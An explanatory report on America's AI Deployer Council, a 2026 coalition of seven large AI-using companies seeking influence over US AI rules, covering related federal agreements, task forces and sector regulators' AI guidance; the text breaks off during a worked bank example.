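# America's AI Deployer Council: large companies that use AI seek a say in US AI rules

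## What is America's AI Deployer Council?

America's AI Deployer Council is a coalition of seven large US companies that want more influence over federal rules on artificial intelligence. Its members are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. The group launched on Thursday 19 November 2026 and gave the news exclusively to Axios. *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026), the Axios report on the launch, quotes from an open letter outlining the group's agenda.

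Between them, the seven companies deliver parcels, build jet engines, cars and tractors, lend money, make medicines and fly passengers. They buy or build AI to run their own businesses, and none of them relies on selling AI models. In the letter, they base their claim to be heard on this difference: "Building AI is one thing. Deploying it in people's everyday lives is another."

### Developers, deployers and integrators

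People who write AI rules sort companies by what each one does with a model. Suppose, for example, that a bank wants to catch thieves using stolen cards, so it pays an AI company for access to a general-purpose model. The bank's engineers write software that picks out odd-looking payments, sends the details of each one to the model with instructions, and gets back an estimate of how likely fraud is. The bank then decides how high the estimate must be before the software freezes a card, and when a member of staff has to look first.

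The company that trained the model is the developer, and the bank that uses it in its own operations is the deployer. When the software wrongly freezes a customer's card, the customer calls the bank. The customer has no contract with the developer and probably doesn't know which company it is.

Many banks would rather buy that software than write it. A software firm that builds another company's model into a fraud product and sells it to a bank is an integrator. The bank is still the deployer, but it now has a supplier between it and the people who trained the model. A company can also hold two roles at once. For example, a bank that trains a fraud model on its own payment records is both developer and deployer.

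Integrators have their own lobbying group with a confusingly similar name, the AI Integrators Council (2025). Eight technology companies (Alteryx, Atlassian, Box, Docusign, Peraton, SAIC, Salesforce and Twilio) launched it in June of that year, arguing that "developer" and "deployer" are too few categories. The group warned that lawmakers who use only those two may give companies duties that don't fit their place in the chain, or leave a risk that nobody has to deal with. In the fraud example, a law that names only developers and deployers would leave it unclear who has to test the finished product, since the AI company never saw it and the bank didn't build it. According to Axios (2025), the integrators also wanted to talk to lawmakers about how people use AI in everyday products such as Docusign and Box. The two councils have no members in common, and their interests could conflict, since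 companies at each point in the chain have a reason to prefer that the duty fall on others.

The deployer's basic difficulty is that it is responsible for a system it can only partly inspect. The bank knows its customers, but the developer knows how it trained the model, what its tests found and when it last changed something. British financial firms have already run into this problem. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting at the Financial Conduct Authority, one of Britain's financial regulators, where a working group listed limited transparency from outside providers among the recurring problems of managing generative AI. Members also noted that suppliers can update the models inside a larger system independently of its other parts. The bank's fraud checks could therefore change from one day to the next without anyone at the bank touching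 them.

Contracts can make the position worse. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes updated terms from one of the biggest AI providers that make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Hospital and media executives made a similar complaint at a congressional briefing in May 2026, organised by the nonprofit Fathom and summarised in its *The Deployers Shaping the Future of the American Economy*. David Reich, president of the Mount Sinai health system, said that a health system taking on an outside product assumes all the liability. Fathom adds that even large companies lack the bargaining power to change this by contract.

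These are deployers' own accounts of their position. A developer could answer that the bank chose the score at which a card freezes and whether a person would check first. The developer controlled neither decision, so it is hard to see why it should pay for a bad one.

The council's complaints mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training, as the think tank Third Way explains. Under the European Union's AI Act, the threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though officials may also designate a model below it based on its abilities. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, instead uses a model's cybersecurity skills. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains that federal agencies are to write classified benchmarks of these skills, and a model that meets them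 is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. This arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that it should not be read as a licensing scheme.

Either way, the definition is about the model, and the dealings that follow are between its developer and the government. A bank that rents a frontier model takes no part in them. The bank can't work out for itself whether the model meets the American benchmarks, because they are classified. Much corporate AI doesn't use frontier models at all. A fraud checker, for example, can run on a small statistical model that the bank trained in-house.

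### What the council has said

Mills reports four concerns, not all from the same source. The general grievance, that corporate America has "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy, comes from the letter. Mills adds, without attributing the point to the council, that Washington has mainly offered seats to frontier AI companies and other technology firms. For instance, six AI companies signed the Accord, a nonbinding safety agreement with the Trump administration, at the White House seven weeks before the council's launch (Nolan, 2026, *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*).

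Other deployers had made the same complaint before the council existed. At the May briefing, Caroline Reppert of the National Retail Federation asked policymakers to include companies like the ones she represents, and objected to limiting talks on AI rules to the technology industry. Fathom lists her audience as including staff from House and Senate committees, along with officials from the Commerce and Energy departments and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that develops technical standards. So at least some deployers were able to make their case to some officials six months before the launch, though a briefing falls far short of a role in drafting the rules. Fathom mentions no connection between that event and the council.

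John Bailey, whom Mills identifies as an adviser to the council, is the main public source for its remaining concerns. One is about incident reporting, meaning a duty or promise to tell a specified body when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Bailey said AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but don't have to tell the businesses using their models, even though these deployers are "still mitigating the risk on the other side".

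In the bank's case, the developer might discover that its model approves a certain kind of forged payment, and tell the federal government but not the bank. The bank would then keep trusting the model, when it could have switched to manual checks that afternoon.

The federal half of that chain was only weeks old when Bailey spoke. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces it to October 2026, when a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Days later, the task force assigned a senior Pentagon official to design a process for doing so. So when Bailey says that companies "have to" report, he is describing a demand that officials had barely begun to work out how to implement. The council's members may be wrong to picture a settled system that leaves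 them out, but an unfinished process is also easier to change.

Bailey also worried about what he called a "kill switch", the technical means and legal power to stop or restrict a model that is already in use. He argued that abruptly shutting down a model after a safety incident could create new risks for companies that had built it into critical systems. Until it found a substitute, a bank that used the model to check payments would have to either let them through unchecked or delay them, leaving customers unable to pay in shops. There was a precedent that June, when federal export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, as *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts.

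Bailey reportedly objects to the suddenness. Mills does not quote him as opposing shutdowns in general, or as suggesting who should decide when a model is too dangerous to leave running. That omission matters because a day's warning would be a much smaller demand on a government facing a dangerous model than a right to keep using the model until a replacement was ready.

The council also wants to make a better case for AI to a sceptical public. "We need to do a better job," Bailey said, adding that this was up to developers as well as deployers. Both groups want the public to view AI more favourably, so the council would be promoting the developers' product along with its own members' use of it. That is a little odd beside the rest of its agenda, because on incidents its members want something that developers don't currently have to give them.

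Mills points to the November 2026 elections as a sign of the public's mood, but it is less clear how far those results bear on the council's members. Bailey and Torres (2026), in *This Election Season, Data Centers Broke the Party Script*, see the year's races for governor as a sign that AI and its infrastructure are becoming separate political debates. If they are right, a voter who opposes a nearby data centre may have no opinion about how Pfizer uses a model to look for drugs.

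### Who speaks for it, and what it has not disclosed

The council's adviser has the same name as the first author of that article, John Bailey, but it is unconfirmed that they are the same person. Mills gives only the adviser's name and role. A John Bailey who works on AI policy is vice chair of the board of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy nonprofit. The Federation describes him as a non-resident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, the think tank that published the article on the elections, and as a former domestic policy adviser in the Bush White House. He would be a plausible choice for the job, but his biography doesn't mention the council, the article has no evident link to it, and the name is common.

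It would be useful to know more about Bailey, because the two most specific complaints anyone has made on the council's behalf, the incident gap and the kill switch, both come from his comments to a reporter. They may also appear in the letter, or they may be his own examples. Mills quotes no executive from any of the seven companies.

Searches for the letter's wording, the council's name and the members' names turn up no full text of the letter, no council website and no statement by a member company. Axios is therefore the only known source for the council's agenda. The passages that Mills quotes from the letter are about who deserves a hearing and don't propose what any rule should require.

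Mills also reports no budget, staff, chair or membership fee, and does not say whether other companies may join. It is unclear whether the council is an incorporated association or just a name under which seven companies signed a letter. It is also unclear whether it has registered to lobby. Federal law gives lobbyists 45 days to register after a client hires them or they first contact officials on its behalf, so a missing entry in the weeks after the launch would prove little.

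The council also has no reported position on any bill, including two that could help or hurt its members. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the first, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using a company's accounts and software. Under the bill, both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability if an agent hacks into something, according to Dickinson Wright. The second, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is a draft that two members of the House released in June. According to Lau and colleagues, it would impose audits on the largest developers and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

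At least one council member, JPMorgan, has another channel to the government. It helped found the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, in which companies share information about threats such as cyberattacks and plan how to withstand them. In the summer of 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began expanding the alliance to deal with AI. CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*, citing two unnamed sources, reports outreach to more than 40 companies, including banks, utilities, railways and airlines. The alliance is mainly concerned with security, while the council wants a say in AI rules. But the sources said the plan included working with the Trump administration on AI's risks and safeguards against them. They described this effort three months before JPMorgan joined a letter about corporate America's absence from the conversation.

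## Who had a say in Washington's AI policy before the council?

Companies that mainly use AI were not party to any of the main federal AI agreements of 2026. But some helped build a federal cybersecurity project that year, and at least one council member had already given the White House written views on AI rules. So whether corporate America was "left out of the conversation" depends on what counts as taking part.

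A company can send officials a written comment, which they are free to ignore. Officials can also consult a company before they decide. Or a company can be a party to an agreement and perhaps influence its wording. The passages Mills quotes from the council's letter don't specify which of these its members wanted and didn't get.

### Agreements with the government

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Under the agreements, the centre is to evaluate the companies' models before release, so that officials can weigh any safety risks in time to deal with them.

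All three companies are developers. A deployer probably could not have signed the same agreement, since an airline that rents its models has no unreleased ones to hand over. Deployers might still contribute to the testing. A bank, for example, knows which mistakes would hurt its customers most and could suggest that the testers look for them. It could also ask to see the results before relying on the model.

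The Accord followed in September. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarises reporting by Semafor and Politico on its origins. The idea came out of a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before President Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

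The dinner took place only the week before the signing, which left little time for anyone outside this circle to comment on the draft.

None of the seven council members appears on the guest list for the lunch. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), published a few hours before the event, names the people who had accepted. Besides Trump and Johnson, it lists ten government officials and 19 people from business. The business guests were from AI developers, chipmakers, software companies and investment firms, and none were from a bank, airline or drug company. The closest to an exception was Jeff Bezos, whose company Amazon runs warehouses and delivers parcels much as FedEx does, but also builds AI models and rents computers to other developers.

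Integrators were somewhat better represented on the list than deployers. It included Bill McDermott, the chief executive of ServiceNow, which sells other businesses software with AI built into it.

Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both attended the lunch, but Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the agreement. The companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI.

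Those six companies promised what the one-page text calls four layers of controls and audits. Under the first two, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and will try to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and fix any problems. The other two layers are an audit by an outside firm and a review by the company's board of directors, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

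The Accord had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. Trump called its standards "morally binding". He also told reporters that the developers had broadly agreed on "self-regulation" (Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police' AI technology*).

An agreement about how developers check their own models mostly needs developers' signatures, since a customer like Pfizer can't promise to monitor the training of a model it rents. Companies that use AI have a fairer complaint about another clause, in which the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. Those standards may determine how much testing a model has had before Pfizer's staff use it. Five of the six signatories are leading model developers and the sixth sells them chips, so the suppliers will be setting standards for their own products. If a large customer had taken part,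 it might have asked, for example, whether buyers would get to see the auditor's findings.

The council's launch did not change who was in the room, at least not immediately. On 3 December, two weeks later, members of the administration's AI task force met the same six companies to set dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each signatory is to do |
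|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The White House named no other company as present, so the council's complaint is accurate about agreements. The same complaint would be true of consumer groups and of every AI developer outside a small group, so the government did not single out deployers.

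### Consultation

It is harder to tell whom officials consulted, because they have published little about it. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right were still urging the White House to publish the voluntary framework for frontier models that Executive Order 14409 had called for (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

People who hadn't seen the document couldn't comment usefully on it. Officials may have shown it privately to banks or airlines, but there doesn't seem to be a public list of the companies they spoke to. The episode is good evidence that the process was closed to most people, but weaker evidence that officials ignored deployers in particular.

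The task force should be more open to them. Trump announced it on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) reproduces, he gave it the job of coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies.

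"Critical infrastructure" means the systems that a country can't easily do without, such as power, water, banking and transport. JPMorgan, FedEx and United fit that description fairly well, and a tractor maker fits it less obviously. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists agriculture, financial services and transport among the sectors whose AI risks the task force will examine. The task force's work therefore covers the businesses of at least four of the council's seven members.

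The task force first met on 15 October and set up three committees, which cover critical infrastructure, law enforcement and incident reporting. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, leads the critical infrastructure committee. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* also quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, on the need to stay "in dialogue with the frontier labs". He made no similar promise about the labs' customers in the remarks that CNA reports.

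Two outsiders also take part in the work: David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Neither is there to represent companies that use AI.

It isn't known which companies Kupor's committee has met. Being on a list of groups to engage with is at best an invitation, and a company could reasonably want more, since the task force may recommend rules that apply to it. In a television interview in October, Clayton spoke of requiring "frontier labs and other participants" in AI to address harms, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The phrase is vague enough to cover deployers.

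Clayton may also allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for AI safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have a self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and can fine those who break them. If an AI version admitted only developers, a bank would have to accept its suppliers' definition of a safe product or try to negotiate a stricter one in its contracts.

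None of this was settled when the council launched, five weeks after the first meeting. The task force has 120 days to report to the president, which puts its deadline in February 2027, so the council had well over two months left to make its case. Mills doesn't report whether the council has approached the task force, but Kupor's committee would be an obvious place to start.

### Gold Eagle

The best evidence against the council's claim is Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let hackers into a system. Executive Order 14409 called for it, and the administration launched it on 14 July 2026. AI models had become able to find these flaws in large numbers, which helps both defenders and attackers. Many companies also run the same software, so without coordination they could all waste time looking for the same flaw.

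Suppose a model finds a security hole in a free program that a bank, a railway and a hospital all use. Under the plan described in Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the clearinghouse would confirm that the hole is real, decide how urgent it is and coordinate the distribution of a patch. The railway could then fix its systems without having to find the hole itself.

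The White House (2026) credits "American critical infrastructure companies" and makers of open-source software with building the system. If that is right, companies outside the AI industry helped to build it, rather than just submitting comments, four months before the council's letter.

The White House did not name the participants, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says the Treasury's public statements suggest an early emphasis on financial institutions. Some large banks therefore probably took part, but the involvement of JPMorgan and the council's other six members is unconfirmed.

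Gold Eagle also gives those outside government only a limited say. Under the executive order, the clearinghouse consists of six senior officials, including the Treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency. Companies collaborate with them voluntarily. Two weeks after the launch, the administration had not explained how a company could take part, what would keep its information confidential or how officials would decide which flaws to fix first, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

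More importantly, Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, while the council's adviser is worried about failures and shutdowns of the AI models themselves. The administration is developing its framework for frontier models separately, and Gold Eagle does not change it. A bank's security team could have spent the summer helping the Treasury rank software flaws without anyone asking the bank for its view on the release of a new model.

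So the claim is too sweeping on consultation. Some companies that use AI worked closely with the government on security, and the task force has promised to engage with more of them. There is no public sign that officials sought deployers' views on the rules for frontier models before the council launched, though much of the work on those rules took place in private.

### Written comments

Deployers did have a chance to comment on AI policy, so the claim that they were "left out" is wrong if it means they had none. JPMorgan itself sent the White House its views in 2025, when the administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, a statement of national policy. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarises the bank's submission, which was among thousands the government released that April.

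JPMorgan was then running more than 500 AI and machine-learning systems. It argued that existing banking rules, such as those on models, outside suppliers and data, were well suited to AI. It wanted bank regulators to lead on banks' use of AI, and it asked for the same standards to apply to other firms that offer financial services, for instance when they use AI to decide who gets a loan. It also wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Uber, which uses AI to run its ride-hailing service, similarly argued for relying on existing laws first.

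In 2025, JPMorgan mainly argued that its own regulators could handle AI. PYMNTS's summary of the bank's requests doesn't mention being told about a model's failures or coping with its withdrawal. Joining a council that wants a bigger role in national AI policy looks like a change of emphasis.

The two positions can be reconciled because, since 2025, the White House has made its own arrangements with frontier developers, and these affect the models that banks pay to use. A bank's good relationship with the Federal Reserve gives it little influence over an agreement between the president and OpenAI.

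It is also hard to know whether the comment had any effect. The finished plan called for removing onerous regulations that hold back AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That may have pleased JPMorgan, but it also pleased many other companies that had asked for lighter or more uniform rules, and the administration already favoured deregulation.

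Trade associations also speak for large companies. Business Roundtable, whose members are chief executives of large US companies, published detailed advice in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*. The document is undated, but Business Roundtable probably wrote it before June 2025, because the group asks for funding for the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that month.

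Two of its requests are close to the council's concerns. It wanted policymakers to involve the affected parties in defining "high-risk" AI. It also wanted ways of evaluating risk that would give both developers and deployers the information they need to use AI safely. This second request is a more general version of Bailey's complaint about incidents.

Big business had a well-organised lobby that was raising deployers' need for information with policymakers, probably more than a year before the council existed. But if Bailey is right about the remaining gap, the lobbying didn't achieve much on this point. The council would have a better case if it complained that deployers had little influence, rather than that they were absent from the discussion.

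### How the council compares with other coalitions

The AI Integrators Council and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure both overlap with the council's territory.

| | America's AI Deployer Council | AI Integrators Council | Alliance for Critical Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known members | FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere, United Airlines | Alteryx, Atlassian, Box, Docusign, Peraton, SAIC, Salesforce, Twilio | JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others |
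| Purpose | To give companies that use AI more influence over AI rules | To explain integrators' role to policymakers and argue for rules that fit it | To plan for and share information about cyber, physical and geopolitical threats, now with more attention to AI |
| What it wants | A hearing for deployers; its adviser has also raised incident reporting and sudden shutdowns | Recognition of integration as a separate role in AI policy | Cooperation with officials on identifying AI risks and solving problems as they arise |

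The AI Integrators Council has the clearest request. A lawmaker who agreed with it could add a third category of company to a bill and give that category suitable duties. The integrators made their request in June 2025, about 17 months before the deployers organised. Their launch statement named an executive director, Wes McClelland, and gave a website and a press contact. The deployers' council has bigger and better-known members, but it has published much less about what it wants or who runs it.

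Deployers can't simply rely on the integrators to speak for them. Both would benefit from knowing more about the models they depend on, but they may disagree about who is responsible when a product fails.

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure has more in common with the council, since many of its prospective members also buy their AI from others. Dimon has personally asked the heads of other banks and of IT companies to join. The revamped alliance plans to work with the government on AI, and one of CNA's sources expected it to be fully functional by the end of 2026.

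That plan for consultation doesn't show that any took place, and the alliance had not disclosed the results of its recruiting when CNA reported on it in August. A group that shares warnings about cyberattacks can help a railway protect its signals, but it isn't necessarily the right body to argue about what a developer should owe its customers.

JPMorgan is the only company known to belong to both the alliance and the council. It also commented on the AI Action Plan, so its engagement with federal AI policy is the best documented of the seven. The others may have commented too, since PYMNTS describes only eight of the thousands of submissions. Based on public information, the claim of having been left out is least convincing for JPMorgan and may be more accurate for a company such as Deere or Pfizer.

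## What do the seven companies use AI for, and who already regulates them?

The seven companies use two broad kinds of AI. The first is general-purpose language models, which they mostly rent from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The second is specialised software that helps steer cars, distinguishes weeds from crops or finds worn turbine blades, and the companies often train it themselves. The council's complaints about suppliers mainly concern the rented models, since General Motors, for example, can learn of failures in its own driver-assistance software without relying on an outside developer.

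All seven companies already answer to federal regulators. Bank regulators have written the most detailed guidance on AI that companies buy from others, so JPMorgan has more official guidance than the other members on the problem the council is raising. Very little of that guidance is binding.

### What the companies use AI for

JPMorgan had put AI to about 1,000 uses by September 2026, but only 5% of them, or about 50, had a "significant" impact, according to *5 % seulement des cas d'usage IA ont un impact «significatif»* (Ducellier, 2026). "Impact" here probably means business results, and a bank can depend on a system that earns it very little.

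JPMorganChase's letters to shareholders describe its LLM Suite, which gives staff access to large language models, as "homegrown". The bank built the platform, but according to Realtid's *JP Morgan-anställda omplaceras*, a Swedish article that draws on CNBC's reporting, it uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Employees using the bank's own software may therefore be reading answers from another company's model, and if that model starts making a new kind of mistake, the mistake will reach them too.

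The bank doubled its uses of generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) within a year, mainly in customer service and its technology department. Realtid also reports, from a presentation to investors, that the cost of handling each fraud case fell by 11% and software engineers' productivity rose by 10%. These figures cover whole departments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from AI. Staff in the private bank, which serves wealthy clients, use AI for investment research and taking on new customers, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan’s private bank using AI to make advisers more efficient* (2026).

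John Deere's best-known AI system, See & Spray, uses cameras mounted along a sprayer's arms. A computer on the machine identifies weeds in the images and opens only the nozzles above them, so the farmer uses less herbicide. The system runs on the sprayer and does not depend on a rented language model. Deere says farmers used it on more than five million acres in 2025. The company acquired the underlying technology in 2017, when it bought a start-up called Blue River Technology.

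General Motors has both kinds of AI in its cars. Its Super Cruise system steers and controls the car's speed on mapped roads while a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. The driver can let go of the wheel but remains responsible. In October 2025 GM said the system could be used on about 600,000 miles of North American roads, and announced that it would add Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, as a voice assistant from 2026. Losing Gemini would inconvenience a driver looking for a restaurant, while a fault in Super Cruise could cause a crash. But GM controls Super Cruise and would be the first to investigate a fault.

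GE Aerospace has developed a tool that helps technicians inspect turbine blades inside jet engines. It picks out the images that most need a human's attention, which saves time and makes inspections more consistent. The company also built an assistant with Microsoft, using general-purpose models, and launched it in 2024 for its roughly 52,000 employees.

FedEx has worked with Dexterity, a California robotics company, on robots that load parcels into trailers. The AI has to decide where to put each box without knowing exactly which boxes will come next. FedEx buys this system from an outside supplier, but the system is specialised, and a warehouse could presumably go back to loading by hand.

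United Airlines uses generative AI to draft messages that tell passengers why their flight is late. A wrong explanation could annoy or mislead them, but it wouldn't affect the flight's safety. The airline's older ConnectionSaver software works out whether a departing plane can wait for passengers with tight connections and still arrive on time.

Pfizer uses language models through Amazon's cloud service to search and summarise scientific documents. It also works on drug discovery with XtalPi, a company that combines AI with simulations of molecules. Chemists can use such simulations to decide which compounds to make in the laboratory. The two companies expanded their partnership in June 2025.

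Most of these details, apart from JPMorgan's, come from announcements the companies and their suppliers made in 2024 and 2025. Such announcements tend to describe successes, and some of the systems will have changed since. The announcements also rarely show how much losing a particular model would hurt a company, which is the most useful information for judging the council's concerns.

Still, the examples suggest that the members depend on frontier models to very different degrees. Many JPMorgan employees use rented models in their everyday work. Deere and GM use their own AI for their most safety-critical tasks. Their programmers probably use rented models to write code, so an AI developer's failure could still affect a tractor or a car indirectly, but the companies could test the code first.

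### Drugs, aircraft, cars and tractors

Pfizer uses AI to look for new drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the drugs but doesn't approve the AI, so a promising molecule has to pass the same laboratory tests and clinical trials whether or not Pfizer used AI to find it.

The agency takes more interest when AI produces evidence about whether a drug is safe or effective. In January 2025 it published draft guidance with a seven-step process for deciding how far to trust a model. The company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Finally, it plans suitable tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that purpose.

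In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. It wants to use a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for observation. Relying on the model alone would be high risk, because a mistake could send home someone who then needs emergency treatment. The company would need strong evidence that the model works. In a second example, a factory uses a model to check how much medicine is in each vial. The factory also measures a sample of vials independently, so it relies less on the model.

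The draft excludes drug discovery, along with office work that doesn't affect patients' safety or the reliability of a study, so much of what Pfizer does with language models probably falls outside it. In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart agreed on ten general principles for using AI in drug development. The FDA may have revised its draft since then, but its basic approach is to look at the specific job a model does.

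Aviation has a stricter system for anything that becomes part of an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies designs before they enter service. For critical software, engineers usually trace the code back to written requirements and test that it meets them. This works badly for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers learned from data, and engineers cannot trace an ability such as recognising a runway to any one of them.

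The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The first kind is easier to certify because engineers have tested the same version that flies. A bank that rents a model faces a similar difficulty when the developer keeps updating it, because the bank may be using a version it hasn't tested.

None of the AI described above at GE Aerospace or United flies a plane. GE's inspection tool is used in maintenance, where technicians follow approved procedures and a certified repair organisation is responsible for the result. The Department of Transportation can also penalise airlines for treating passengers unfairly or deceptively, which could include giving false explanations for delays, whether or not AI wrote them.

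Cars are regulated more loosely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, but carmakers certify that their own vehicles comply and don't need the agency's permission before selling a new driver-assistance feature. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, by investigating defects and ordering recalls. An order it revised in June 2025 required carmakers to report certain serious crashes involving systems such as Super Cruise.

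Federal law also requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to notify the affected owners and repair their cars for free. The council's adviser seems to want something similar from AI developers. GM must already warn its customers about safety defects, but it may not get similar warnings from the companies whose AI models it rents.

Deere has no regulator equivalent to the FAA or the FDA. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates the herbicides in its sprayers and how farmers may use them, and workplace safety law covers some of the dangers of farm machinery. But no federal agency has to approve the software that identifies weeds. General workplace safety rules also cover FedEx's loading robots, although the FAA oversees the company's aircraft.

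### How bank regulators deal with AI

American banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Their regulators worry about "model risk", the chance that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or because someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the main guidance on this, which dated from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, the amount of checking should depend on what is at stake. A model that affects a large part of a bank's lending needs more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for office supplies. The regulators also want "effective challenge", which means having problems looked for by experts who are independent enough to be objective and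 senior enough to get changes made.

A bank still has this responsibility when it buys a model from another company. The regulators recognise that a supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret, but they consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and the data behind it, and to check its performance.

However, a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". So the regulators' main guidance on models covers a small fraud model that a bank trained in-house, but not a frontier model from OpenAI. This complicates JPMorgan's argument, made a year earlier in 2025, that existing bank rules were already well suited to AI.

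The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that, despite the exclusion, generative AI remains subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general. The regulators also planned to ask for the industry's views on the subject. Joint guidance from 2023 covers banks' relationships with outside suppliers, from choosing a company to ending the contract.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, including JPMorgan's main bank, filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the administration's new term for AI, announced a framework for OCC examiners that mainly covers generative AI and agents. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

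Its main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple program with permission to start payments could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal documents. Examiners can sort uses into four tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), real-time credit decisions go in the highest tier and AI that assists a human underwriter goes in the second.

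Regulators can't act against a bank merely for departing from the April guidance, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But an examiner who has read it will know what to ask, so a sensible bank will prepare answers. State bank supervisors issued a separate framework in September, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes.

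### One model from purchase to replacement

The bank in the earlier example wants a general-purpose model to help it spot stolen cards. The numbers below are invented, and the bank follows the regulators' suggestions even where it doesn't have to.

The bank starts by writing down what the system is for. For example, it may read payment records and freeze a card for up to 24 hours, but it may not close an account or contact the police. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains why testable limits are useful. An engineer can check whether the system ever freezes a card for more than 24 hours, but "help with fraud" is too vague to test. Under the framework, the bank may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if it looks reasonable.

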